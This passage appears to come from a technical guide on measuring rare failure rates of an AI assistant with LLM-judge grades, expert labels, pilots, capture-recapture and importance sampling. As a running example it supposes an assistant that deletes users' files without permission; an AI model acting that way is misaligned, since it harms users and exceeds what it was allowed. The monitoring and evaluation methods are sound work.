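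$$c + q + (1-q)\,\pi$$

Each failure the judge catches enters the estimate with weight 1. Each failure it misses enters with weight 1/π, but only with probability π. For a rare failure, the variance multiplied by the number of graded transcripts is therefore close to

$$\theta\left(s + \frac{1-s}{\pi}\right)$$

A larger π raises the cost and lowers the variance. Multiplying the two expressions and minimizing over π gives

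$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{(c+q)(1-s)}{(1-q)\,s}}$$

which is 4.8% for the company. The budget then pays for grading about 145,000 transcripts and labeling about 8,550 of them.

| Group | Transcripts | Labels | Failures found, on average | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,580 | 1,580 | 131 | 1 |
| Passed | 143,700 | 6,970 | 0.7 | 20.6 |

The standard error is 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for 10,000 random labels. To get the same precision from random labels, the company would need about 49,000, nearly five times its budget.

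The company doesn't have to convert the verdicts into calibrated probabilities for this. With raw verdicts and a random choice of which transcripts to label, the best policy was to label all of them. But Proposition 2 gives practically the same answer for raw and calibrated grades, because the expert checks every flagged transcript and the judge's misleading verdict on it drops out of the estimate.

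The policy requires at least 145,000 transcripts. If the company had only 50,000, it would grade them all, label the flagged ones and use the rest of the money to label about 18% of the others. The standard error would then be 0.017 points.

The saving holds up across failure rates. The table gives the budget needed to match labels alone, for the company's judge and prices.

| True failure rate | Best mixture, random labels | Best mixture, chosen labels |
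|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 25% |
| 1% | 68% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 100% (labels alone) | 20% |

Choosing the items hardly matters when one transcript in ten is a failure. It becomes essential when failures are rare.

### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarize uneven weights by an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. The usual formula, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

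$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If half of 100 labels have weight 1 and half have weight 9, the effective sample size is 61. This drop from 100 is the right penalty for selecting unevenly on a trait unrelated to failure, as transcript length sometimes is.

The company's 8,550 labels have an effective sample size of 49,000, but Kish's formula gives about 7,100, which wrongly suggests that the selection did harm. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here, nearly all of the failures found have a weight of 1, and the large weights belong almost entirely to good transcripts, which contribute zero. A company that used the formula to compare designs would reject the better one. It should compare estimated variances instead, although those have a problem of their own.

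### The misses that never turn up

The 6,970 labels on passed transcripts contain 0.7 failures on average. About 70% of the estimate's variance comes from whether the expert happens to find none, one or two. Each failure found adds 0.014 percentage points to an estimate whose true value is 0.1%.

In about half of all samples, the expert finds no missed failures in the passed group. The estimate then uses only the failures among the flagged transcripts and centers on 0.09%. The estimated variance within the passed group is zero, so the company would calculate a standard error of 0.008 percentage points instead of 0.014. With 131 failures among the flagged transcripts, it would report an interval from 0.075% to 0.106%. Intervals from such samples contain the true rate only about 73% of the time. Across all samples, the figure is about 87% rather than the nominal 95%, and nearly all the intervals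 that exclude the true rate are too low.

An exact bound on the passed group avoids this. If 0.053% of passed transcripts were failures, a sample of 6,970 would still contain none 2.5% of the time, so even after finding none, the passed group could add up to 0.052 percentage points to the total failure rate. A similar limit for the flagged group is 0.107 points, so the company can be at least 95% confident that the total is below 0.16%. Adding the two limits is somewhat cautious. Even so, 10,000 random labels with ten failures would give an exact upper limit of 0.17%, which is hardly worse. Most of the fivefold saving therefore disappears if the company mainly wants to show that the rate is not too high. The method helps more with the lower limit, because 131 confirmed failures show that the rate is above 0.075% with much more certainty than ten could.

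The problem gets worse as failures get rarer. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the formula still predicts a fivefold saving, but in 93% of samples the expert finds no missed failures. In most of the other samples, the expert finds just one, which more than doubles the estimate.

Since the passed transcripts yield so little, the company could skip them and label only the flagged ones. With the whole budget, it could grade about 479,000 transcripts, label all 5,200 or so that the judge flags, and find about 430 failures. The estimate would center on 0.090% with a standard error of 0.004 percentage points. If the judge catches 90% of failures, this estimate is more accurate than the one from the unbiased design, with a root mean squared error of 0.011 points compared with 0.014.

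But the flagged transcripts include none of the failures the judge missed, so the company can't use them to find out whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 50%. The company labels some passed transcripts to check for misses. The table shows what it can learn from 6,970 of these labels when the true failure rate is 0.1%.

| True sensitivity | Estimate from flagged transcripts alone | Failures among 6,970 passed transcripts, on average | Chance of finding none |
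|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.070% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.050% | 3.5 | 3% |

They can't measure a good judge's misses precisely, but they will usually expose a bad judge.

If the company also wants to report the judge's sensitivity, it needs to weight the same labels. The judge flagged more than 99% of all the failures found, which makes it look almost perfect. With the weights, the sensitivity estimate is 100% if the expert finds no failures that the judge missed, about 86% if the expert finds one, and about 76% if the expert finds two.

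### Guessing the judge's errors wrongly

The best policy depends on the judge's error rates, which the company has to guess or estimate beforehand. A wrong guess can raise the variance of the final estimate but doesn't bias it, because the company still knows the probability it gave each item of getting an accurate label. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the increase in variance is at most bδ, where b is the largest possible squared error of a grade and δ is the average amount by which the inverse-probability weights exceed the ideal ones. The variance can rise a lot if the company trusts the judge too much on items where it often errs, because those items then get very large weights.

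Suppose the company believed its judge caught 99% of failures. It would grade 283,000 transcripts and label only 1.5% of the passed ones, so each missed failure it found would count 68 times. It would expect a standard error of 0.008 points, but the real one would be 0.017. Labeling too many passed transcripts does much less harm. If the company labeled 10% of them, about twice the ideal share, the standard error would rise only from 0.0143 to 0.0151 points. It would also find slightly more of the missed failures, each with half the weight. A company unsure of its judge should therefore label more passed transcripts than the formula gives, though as the share approaches 100%, the design becomes the same as using labels alone.

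### What the experiments found

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the policy on real data, though on common outcomes rather than rare ones. In one task, they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The accurate label was the majority preference of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a human vote. The cheap grade was a win probability from Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's preferences. They took the expected squared error to be g(1−g), where g is this probability. This is correct if the probabilities are well calibrated. They chose the policy's other settings using comparisons between other models.

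To reach a root mean squared error of 5 percentage points, the policy needed about 40% of the budget that accurate labels alone would take. The savings were larger for more precise targets. But random labeling at the best fixed rate did nearly as well, because Gemma's uncertainty didn't vary much across comparisons.

The researchers then built a dataset with more variation by keeping only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. On this easy/hard split, which they call a "partly manipulated" scenario, the policy needed about 50% of the baseline budget for the same error, and its advantage over random labeling was clearly larger. This result shows that the theory works when items differ enough in difficulty, but it doesn't show how often they do.

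On Attributed Question Answering, human raters had judged whether a system's answer was correct and supported by the document it cited. The noisy grade came from an 11-billion-parameter model that estimated whether the document supported the answer. The policy again beat using labels alone, and again beat random labeling only slightly.

The company's figures suggest that this is normal for common outcomes. At a failure rate of 10%, choosing which items to label lowers its bill only from 29% to 25% of the labels-only budget. The paper's simulations suggest that the gain is also small because yes/no grades can be wrong by at most 1, which limits how much the expected error can vary. An accurate judge rarely errs, so the expected error varies even less.

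Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared the policy with an ideal version that used the actual error of each grade, and found that the ideal often did far better. They conclude that better estimates of a judge's uncertainty are worth pursuing. That is reasonable, but the gap overstates how much such estimates could help, because anyone who knew the actual error of every grade would already know every true label. In the company's case, the ideal policy would label only the 1% of transcripts that the judge got wrong and save 98% of the budget. An uncertainty score could come close to that only if it distinguished real failures from false alarms, and then the company could use the score itself as the judge.

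### When screening pays in disease surveys

Surveys of mental illness have used this design for decades, with a short questionnaire as the cheap measurement and a clinician's interview as the accurate label. The statistician W. Edwards Deming wrote an essay on it in 1977, which the Deming Institute describes as being about a study to estimate the share of a community affected by a defined psychiatric disorder. In 1989, Shrout and Newman addressed how to design such surveys for rare disorders.

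Whether the questionnaire pays for itself depends on its price, its sensitivity and how many people it flags. When a disorder is rare and clinicians interview everyone who screens positive, the cost of the best design, as a fraction of the cost of interviews alone, is approximately

$$\left(\sqrt{(c+q)\,s}+\sqrt{(1-q)(1-s)}\right)^2$$

A questionnaire that costs a fifth as much as an interview, catches 70% of cases and flags 15% of people saves essentially none of the budget, so the survey might as well skip it. If it caught 90% of cases, it would save 27%. If it still caught only 70% but cost a hundredth as much as an interview, it would save about 30%.

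These savings are modest, and *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) likewise concludes that such designs are "not necessarily justified on efficiency grounds". An automated judge is easier to justify than most questionnaires because it is very cheap and flags few items. By the same formula, the company's judge would be worth using even if a grade cost half as much as a label. If the company chose which items to label at random, the judge would be worth using only if a grade cost no more than about 2% as much as a label.

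The 2004 paper gives two other reasons to screen. One is that the survey may need to find cases for a later study, such as a clinical trial. The other is ethical, since finding more untreated cases allows more people to be treated. The first reason also applies to the company, whose engineers need examples of failures so they can fix them. The chosen labels turn up about 131 failures, compared with ten from random labels for the same money.

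### A different target calls for different labels

A selection that is good for estimating a rate can be poor for other purposes. *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* (1994) worked out how many test positives and test negatives to verify to measure a test's sensitivity. The best mix saved about half of the verifications for a test that caught 30% of cases, but almost none for tests that caught more than 80%. The company's judge fits this pattern. The best design for estimating its sensitivity puts only about 3% of the labels on flagged transcripts and needs just 4% fewer labels than a random draw, because nearly all of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the passed transcripts, where most of a random sample falls anyway.

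The company, which wants a rate, puts over 80% of its labels on the transcripts that the judge passed. A study of how strongly an outcome is related to an exposure can call for the opposite. Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, looked for the best medical records to check against the original charts in such a study. Checking every record is expensive. One HIV clinic spends more than $60,000 a year to validate the records of about 4,000 patients. In a hypothetical example with 10,000 records and 400 checks, 5,297 records showed neither the outcome nor the exposure, and the best design checked only 11 of them.

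Lotspeich and colleagues also required at least ten checks in every group, because a group's errors can't be estimated without any checks. They analyzed the results with a full statistical model of how the errors arise, which gives more precise estimates than inverse-probability weights if the model is right. The weights don't require such a model, so they are safer for a company that knows little about why its judge misses failures.

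## Running a pilot to set the split

The designs above take the judge's error rates as given, but a company starting out doesn't know them. When the company labels every flagged transcript and a share of the rest, the best share depends on the price ratio, the flagged rate q and the sensitivity s, but not separately on the failure rate. The company can get the price ratio from suppliers' prices and estimate q from a few thousand grades. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because the company has to find failures that the judge passed.

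### The order of work

1. Fix what counts as a failure and how precise the estimate has to be. Suppose the company needs a standard error of 0.015 percentage points.
2. Price both readings, including the cost of obtaining an item, which is added to the price of a grade. If producing a transcript cost 5% of a label, the best share of passed transcripts to label would rise from 4.8% to 8.9%. The standard error would rise from 0.014 to 0.018 points, and the target would be out of reach.
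3. Run a pilot to estimate q, the share of flags that are correct and, as far as possible, s.
4. Compute the standard error of each candidate design (labels alone, a mixture with random labels, a mixture with chosen labels) for every value of s that the pilot leaves plausible.
5. Reserve some labels for auditing the experts' own verdicts. Holding back 5% of the budget raises the standard error by only about 2.6%.
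6. Spend the rest in stages, and recompute the split between them.

### Two published ways to start

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of finding the settings for their policies. In the first, the expensive rater labeled all of the first 200 items. They used these labels to estimate the variances in the formulas and to recalibrate the judge's probabilities. They then averaged the first batch's result with the later result, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated variance. In the second, they transferred the settings from a related dataset, which consisted of comparisons between other pairs of models. Transfer gave the larger improvement over using the expensive rater's labels alone. Starting with 200 labels gave a smaller but consistent improvement, though the graphs leave out the cost of those labels.

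A fully labeled first batch works well when failures are common. In glide's simulation, the trial batch overstated the hallucination rate by nearly half, but the resulting recommendation was still to label 9.3% of the remaining conversations, close to the 8.9% that the true values would have given. The two figures were close because the batch overstated both the variance of the labels and the judge's error, and the rule depends on their ratio.

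The method breaks down at a failure rate of 0.1%. A random batch of 200 transcripts contains no failures with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. In 11% of batches the judge also flags nothing, so the formula for the label share becomes zero divided by zero. Another 71% of batches contain false alarms but no failures. The judge then appears to make only mistakes, and the rule for random labeling leads to labeling everything. The final averaging fails too. A batch without failures has an estimated variance of zero, so it either receives all the weight, which makes the final estimate zero, or leaves the weights undefined. A bigger batch would help, but it takes about 3,000 random labels to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

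Settings transferred from an earlier study of a similar system avoid this problem. The company might use the judge's sensitivity on last year's version of the assistant. The new version may fail in ways that the judge recognizes less easily, and Fiedler's exam-question results showed how much the same judge's performance can vary between models. But a poor transfer, like any wrong guess at the planning stage, makes the design less efficient without biasing the estimate.

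### Starting with the flagged transcripts

A better pilot is for the company to grade 20,000 transcripts and label every one that the judge flags. This costs about as much as 418 labels, 200 for the grades and 218 for the flagged transcripts. On average, the flagged transcripts include 18 failures and 200 false alarms. The company then knows that the false positive rate is close to 1% and that caught failures make up about 0.09% of all transcripts, give or take 0.02 percentage points. The main design labels every flagged transcript anyway, so none of this money is wasted.

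If the judge gives scores, the company can also oversample transcripts that scored high but weren't flagged. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing items into groups, then sampling the likelier defects more heavily within each group. Grouping protects the estimate's precision when the scores are badly calibrated, as they may well be before anyone has checked them.

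The pilot still does not determine s, because it would also have found 18 failures if the judge caught only 45% of failures and the failure rate were 0.2%.

### Planted failures

The company could estimate the judge's sensitivity by making failures on purpose. It could write or generate 200 transcripts that clearly meet its definition of a failure, mix them with ordinary ones and run the judge. If the judge flags 180 of the planted ones, its sensitivity on planted failures is 90%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The grades cost as much as two accurate labels, although writing the transcripts and checking that they are failures may cost far more.

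This assumes that the judge catches planted failures as often as natural ones. People tend to write the failures they can imagine, and a judge's instructions probably describe the same ones. Natural failures that nobody anticipated are more likely to be both absent from the planted set and missed by the judge. Rewording real failures from the flagged transcripts doesn't help, since the judge already caught those. Planted failures are therefore a reasonable basis for planning the split but a weak one for correcting the final estimate.

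### Two detectors and their overlap

Capture–recapture compares two searches to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists devised it to count animals. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is tagged. Researchers have since used it to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions, and the extent of illicit drug use, as *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) notes.

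Suppose the company has a second detector, such as users' complaints, for the same 20,000 transcripts. Experts confirm 18 failures among the judge's flags and 10 among the complaints, and 9 failures appear in both. The judge therefore caught 9 of the 10 failures that users complained about, or 90%. If it caught 90% of all failures, the total is

$$\frac{18 \times 10}{9} = 20$$

The two searches together found 19 different failures, so about one was missed by both. A variant by Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives an estimated total of 19.9 here and still works when the overlap is zero.

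The experts have to confirm the flags before the company applies the formula. Two judges like the company's own would each flag about 218 transcripts, and about 18 would appear on both lists. If the company applied the formula to these raw flags, it would estimate 2,600 failures instead of 20.

The method also depends on the two searches being independent. Suppose the batch contained 30 failures, 10 of which were so subtle that neither the judge nor the users noticed them. The counts could still be 18, 10 and 9. The judge's true sensitivity would be 60%, but the capture–recapture estimate would still be 90%. Two language models reading the same transcript are likely to miss the same subtle failures, so a second detector should rely on different evidence from the first.

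Manufacturers face the same problem with imperfect inspectors. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that one inspector's counts can't separate the defect rate from the detection rate, because few defects and a high detection rate can produce the same counts as many defects and a low one. They show that two independent inspectors are enough, even if nobody records which defects both found, by using how strongly the inspectors' counts rise and fall together across items. With an average of ten defects per item and detection rates of 40% and 70%, the estimate from 100 items averaged 10.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The company can match its detectors' findings transcript by transcript, so it has no reason to discard that information.

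Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, replace the second detector with a random sample that experts label accurately. They wanted to count recurrences of breast cancer among patients in Atlanta, where hospital reports signaled some cases, missed others and raised false alarms. Drawing the second sample at random guarantees that it is independent of the reports. Their estimate of the number of cases is

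$$\text{share of signals that are correct} \times \text{signals} + \frac{\text{missed cases found in the sample}}{\text{sampling rate}}$$

This is essentially the design that labels flagged transcripts heavily and gives more weight to the misses found among the rest. If the company insists on independence, capture–recapture again requires labeling passed transcripts at random. Ge and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 patients, but a random sample of 200 passed transcripts would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of containing a missed failure.

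### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the company plans for a sensitivity of 90%, but the true sensitivity is 60%. It labels 4.8% of passed transcripts and expects a standard error of 0.014 points. The actual standard error is 0.025 points, because there are four times as many missed failures and each one found counts about 21 times. If the company had known the true sensitivity, it would have graded only 73,000 transcripts instead of about 147,000 and labeled 11.8% of those that passed, but this would have reduced the standard error only to 0.023 points.

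| Sensitivity assumed in planning | Passed transcripts labeled | Standard error if the truth is 90% (points) | Standard error if the truth is 60% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0247 |
| 75% | 8.4% | 0.0147 | 0.0236 |
| 60% | 11.8% | 0.0155 | 0.0234 |

Nearly all of the loss in precision comes from having a worse judge rather than from choosing the wrong split. Planning for a sensitivity of 75% loses at most 3% in precision in either case. Even the design for 90% stays better than labels alone as long as the judge catches more than about 30% of failures. The company should therefore spend little on estimating s before it starts, but it should be careful not to promise a precision it can't deliver. With a sensitivity of 60%, reaching its target of 0.015 points would take about 2.4 times its budget.

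Using the guess to correct the result is much more dangerous. If the judge catches 60% of failures, the failures it catches make up 0.06% of transcripts. A company that divides this by its guess of 0.9 reports a failure rate of 0.067%, which is a third too low, and buying more grades won't reveal the mistake.

### How many human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead asks how many human reviews are needed to match a study in which people rate every item. If the items to review are chosen at random, the PPI++ variance formula gives the answer. When the squared correlation is 0.70, 65 reviews and 2,000 LLM grades are enough to match 200 human ratings. Even with unlimited grades, 60 reviews would still be needed.

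Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overestimate the correlation, which leaves the study with too few reviews. If the squared correlation were really 0.50, the 65 reviews and 2,000 grades would be worth 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values. Overestimating the correlation hurts the formula's design more than the company's, because the formula calls for so few reviews on the assumption that the correlation is high.

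Kim also considers giving more reviews to the kinds of item that the judge predicts badly. This saves at most 12.9% when the squared correlations in two groups are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. These examples assume that human ratings vary equally in both groups. The amount of variation differs enormously between the company's flagged and passed transcripts, which is why choosing which ones to label saves so much more.

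A company with several judges also needs labels to work out how to combine their verdicts. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide the labels among ranking the judges, fitting a rule that turns their verdicts into a prediction, and checking which candidate rule works best. A rule can be a simple average or weighted score. It can also be a table with a separate estimate for every pattern of verdicts, which can capture any interaction between judges but needs labels for every pattern, and seven yes/no judges can produce 128 of them.

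Across four benchmarks and several label budgets, the simpler rules had a lower error than the table in 16 of 20 cases, and clearly lower in 11. The table did better in a simulation where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts, but only when there were enough labels to cover the patterns. The benchmarks measure qualities such as users' preferences and the quality of summaries. The case for simple rules is stronger for a rare failure, because the 18 failures in the company's pilot provide little information about 128 patterns. Each additional rule the company tries also raises the chance that the best-scoring rule was just lucky on the validation labels.

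### Revising the split in stages

Lotspeich and colleagues check medical records in two equal waves. In the first wave, they check equal numbers of records from each group defined by the error-prone data. They then estimate the error rates and use them to choose which records to check in the second wave. In simulations, two waves achieved 88% of the efficiency of a design based on the true error rates, and splitting the second wave in two did not improve this further. Simple random samples often contained no records with some combinations of recorded and true values. In one test on HIV records, the analysis of a random sample was unstable or failed in 118 of 1,000 trials.

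Equal numbers suited their purpose of measuring an association, but they can be a poor start for estimating a rate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam-style questions by the model's stated confidence and labeled 200 of them. The typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group and 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size, which was almost as good as the 2.41 from the best possible split. By the standard formula, labeling 200 answers at random without grouping them would give about 2.8. The company would have a similar problem if it divided a first wave of 5,000 labels equally, because 2,500 would go to flagged transcripts and its best design uses only 1,580 there in the whole study.

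Labeling in stages helps the company correct its figures for prices and the flagged rate, but it reveals the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, only slowly. Suppose the company has labeled 3,500 passed transcripts, half the planned number. The chance that it has found no missed failures is 70% if the judge's sensitivity is 90%, and still 24% if it is 60%. Finding two or more would be a much clearer warning of low sensitivity, because the chance of that is 5% at 90% sensitivity and 41% at 60%. It should lead the company to label a larger share of the remaining passed transcripts. Angelopoulos and colleagues' estimator allows such changes, as long as each label keeps the selection probability that applied when the company drew it.

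Old data can replace part of the first wave. Lotspeich and colleagues used an audit of only 40 records from 2009–2010 to choose the first wave of a new audit of 500. They expected even biased information to be better than none, but planned to re-estimate the error rates before choosing the second wave.

### When the accurate label is wrong

All of these designs treat the expert's verdict as the truth, which requires an extremely careful expert when failures are rare. The table shows the failure rate the company would measure with unlimited labels if the true rate were 0.1%.

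| Share of good transcripts that the expert calls failures | Measured rate if the expert misses no failures | Measured rate if the expert misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.051% |
| 0.01% | 0.110% | 0.060% |
| 0.1% | 0.200% | 0.150% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.05% |

An expert who wrongly marks one good transcript in a thousand as bad doubles the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* gives the relative error from such false positives as f/θ, and the judge's false alarms cause the same problem. No split of the budget removes this bias, because every design corrects towards the expert's labels. Correcting the experts' labels would require knowing their false positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, which would take around 100,000 transcripts known for certain to be good.

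A second review of only the transcripts that an expert calls failures would use much less of the budget. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the company's best design would produce about 140 failure verdicts, 132 of them correct, so the second reviews would use less than 2% of the budget. Most of the false verdicts would be among the passed transcripts, where each counts about 21 times. If the second expert's errors were independent of the first's, the second review would catch almost all the false verdicts. If the second expert repeated half of them, the repeated ones would still add 0.05 points to the estimate.

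Second reviews of apparent failures don't catch misses, and people miss more when there is little to find. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven slightly increased the miss rate. If every student has the same chance of being right and it is below one half, a majority is wrong more often than an individual, so at a miss rate of 51.1%, a vote of seven would miss 52.4%. Majority votes did reduce misses when at least 25% of the images showed cancerous cells.

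Expert reviewers of transcripts may well do better than students looking at cells, but they face much rarer failures. The 6,970 passed transcripts in the company's design are expected to contain fewer than one failure. The company can make the reviewers' work less monotonous by shuffling flagged and passed transcripts together and hiding the judge's verdicts. It can also add known failures to measure how many the reviewers miss. Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labeled. Raising their share from 20% to 50% in the practice images that came with feedback reduced misses, as did asking for probabilities instead of yes/no answers.

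Two careful experts may disagree because they read the definition of failure differently, and a majority vote then only records which reading is more popular. Kim's method assumes a well-defined quality on which disagreement is just noise, and she notes that treating human judgment as the standard is a pragmatic choice in many clinical settings. The company should check for differing readings during the pilot. Having a second expert review the 218 flagged transcripts would cost about 2% of the budget and show where the two disagree, in a batch with enough real failures for such disagreements to appear. If they disagree often, the company should rewrite the definition and relabel the batch before it buys anything else.

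## When failures are too rare to appear in the sample

The company's ordinary failures turn up about ten times in 10,000 random labels. Suppose the assistant also has a much worse failure, deleting a user's files without permission, in one conversation in a million. With 100 million conversations a month, this would happen 100 times a month, but a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have a 99% chance of containing no cases.

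### What zero failures show

If the true rate is θ, a random sample of n transcripts contains no failures with probability (1−θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 labels and no failures, the company can say that the rate is probably below 0.03%, which is 300 times the true rate. This assumes experts who miss nothing. If they catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. (A two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% on each side, has 3.7/n in place of 3/n.)

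To estimate the rate rather than bound it, the company needs failures to count. The relative standard error, ε, is the standard error divided by the rate itself. For a random sample it is about 1/√(nθ), so the required sample is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\theta\varepsilon^2}$$

Since nθ is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% always takes about 100 of them.

| True failure rate | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Labels for a relative standard error of 50% | Labels for a relative standard error of 10% |
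|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4 million | 100 million |

The last figure is 10,000 times the company's budget. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the estimate to fall within a fraction ε of the true rate with a stated probability. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is cautious because it holds for any distribution. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% with 95% probability takes 2 billion labels under Chebyshev's inequality, compared with about 384 million under the usual normal approximation.

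### Why squared error favors an answer of zero

If the true failure rate is θ, always estimating zero has a mean squared error of θ², while estimating the rate from a random sample of n labels has a mean squared error of about θ/n. Zero is the better estimate by this measure whenever nθ is below 1, meaning the sample is expected to contain less than one failure. For the file-deleting failure, 10,000 labels give a root mean squared error of 0.001 percentage points, and always estimating zero gives 0.0001. But the zero estimate is the same whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

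Dividing the squared error by θ² only partly helps. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the result is at most 1 for an underestimate, however extreme, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. They prefer the logarithmic error, the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the truth. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate.

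| Estimate | Squared error divided by θ² | Logarithmic error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| A tenth of the true rate | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 times the true rate | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times the true rate | 9,801 | 2 | 3.6 |

The Itakura–Saito loss has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule, so people do best, on average, by reporting the probability they actually expect. Under squared logarithmic error, which is not a proper scoring rule, someone who considers rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 equally likely would do best by reporting one in 10,000, although the average of the two is about one in 2,000.

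An infinite penalty makes it impossible to compare methods that sometimes return zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing each method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in deployment. Their loss gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty, and users can set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

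### Generating different transcripts

Cheap grades and well-chosen labels help the company find failures only if the transcripts it already holds contain some. For a failure with a rate of one in a million, the best design with chosen labels would grade about 150,000 transcripts, and 86% of the time none would contain the failure. The standard error would be 4.5 times the failure rate. Even with a perfect, free judge, the company would need about 3 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

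The company can instead use importance sampling, which means running the assistant under conditions that make the failure more common and then correcting for the change in conditions. The correction resembles the inverse-probability weights for uneven labeling, but it adjusts for an item's chance of being generated rather than its chance of being labeled. The company must therefore be able to run the assistant at will and know how often each kind of item would arise in normal use.

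Suppose one request in 10,000 asks the assistant to free up disk space, and the assistant wrongly deletes files in 1% of these cases. The overall rate is then one in a million. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It assembles 10,000 test requests and makes half of them disk-space requests.
2. It runs the assistant on all of them and has experts label every transcript. They find about 50 failures.
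3. It gives each failure a weight equal to the request's share in real use divided by its share in the test. For disk-space requests this is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.
4. It adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of tests: 50 × 0.0002/10,000 is one in a million.

The relative standard error is about 14%. A random sample of real conversations would need about 50 million labels to match that, 5,000 times as many as importance sampling needs. But the estimate depends on the figure of one request in 10,000. If the real share were twice as high, the estimate would be half the true rate, and more tests wouldn't correct the error.

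### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

Now suppose the assistant also deletes files in one of every million other conversations. The true rate is then about two in a million, half from each kind of failure.

| Kind of request | Share in real use | Share in the test | Weight | Failures expected in 10,000 tests | Added to the estimate by each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.00000002 |
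| All others | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

In 99.5% of such tests, the experts find no failure of the second kind, and the estimate averages one in a million, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, they find one, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but the relative standard error is about 700%, the same as for 10,000 random labels. The company would rarely notice, because it would usually see 50 failures with identical weights and calculate a relative standard error of 14%.

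Yang and colleagues split the variance in a way that separates the two problems. For N tests,

$$(\text{relative standard error})^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where r is the share of tests that fail and χ² measures how unevenly the test raises the frequency of different kinds of failure. It is zero if every kind becomes more common by the same factor. In the example the first term is 199 either way, while the second jumps from zero to about 500,000 when the other kind of failure exists.

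A test that focuses more heavily on known failures can do worse than one without importance sampling. If the company made 99% of its test requests about disk space, each failure on another request would have a weight of 100, and the relative standard error would rise to about 5,000%. Lam and Meesena call such methods "double-edged swords" for this reason.

The problem is worse for text because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the modified model's. If the modified model gives each token in a 50-token output 10% less probability than the original does, the output's weight is about 194.

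### Training a copy of the model to fail

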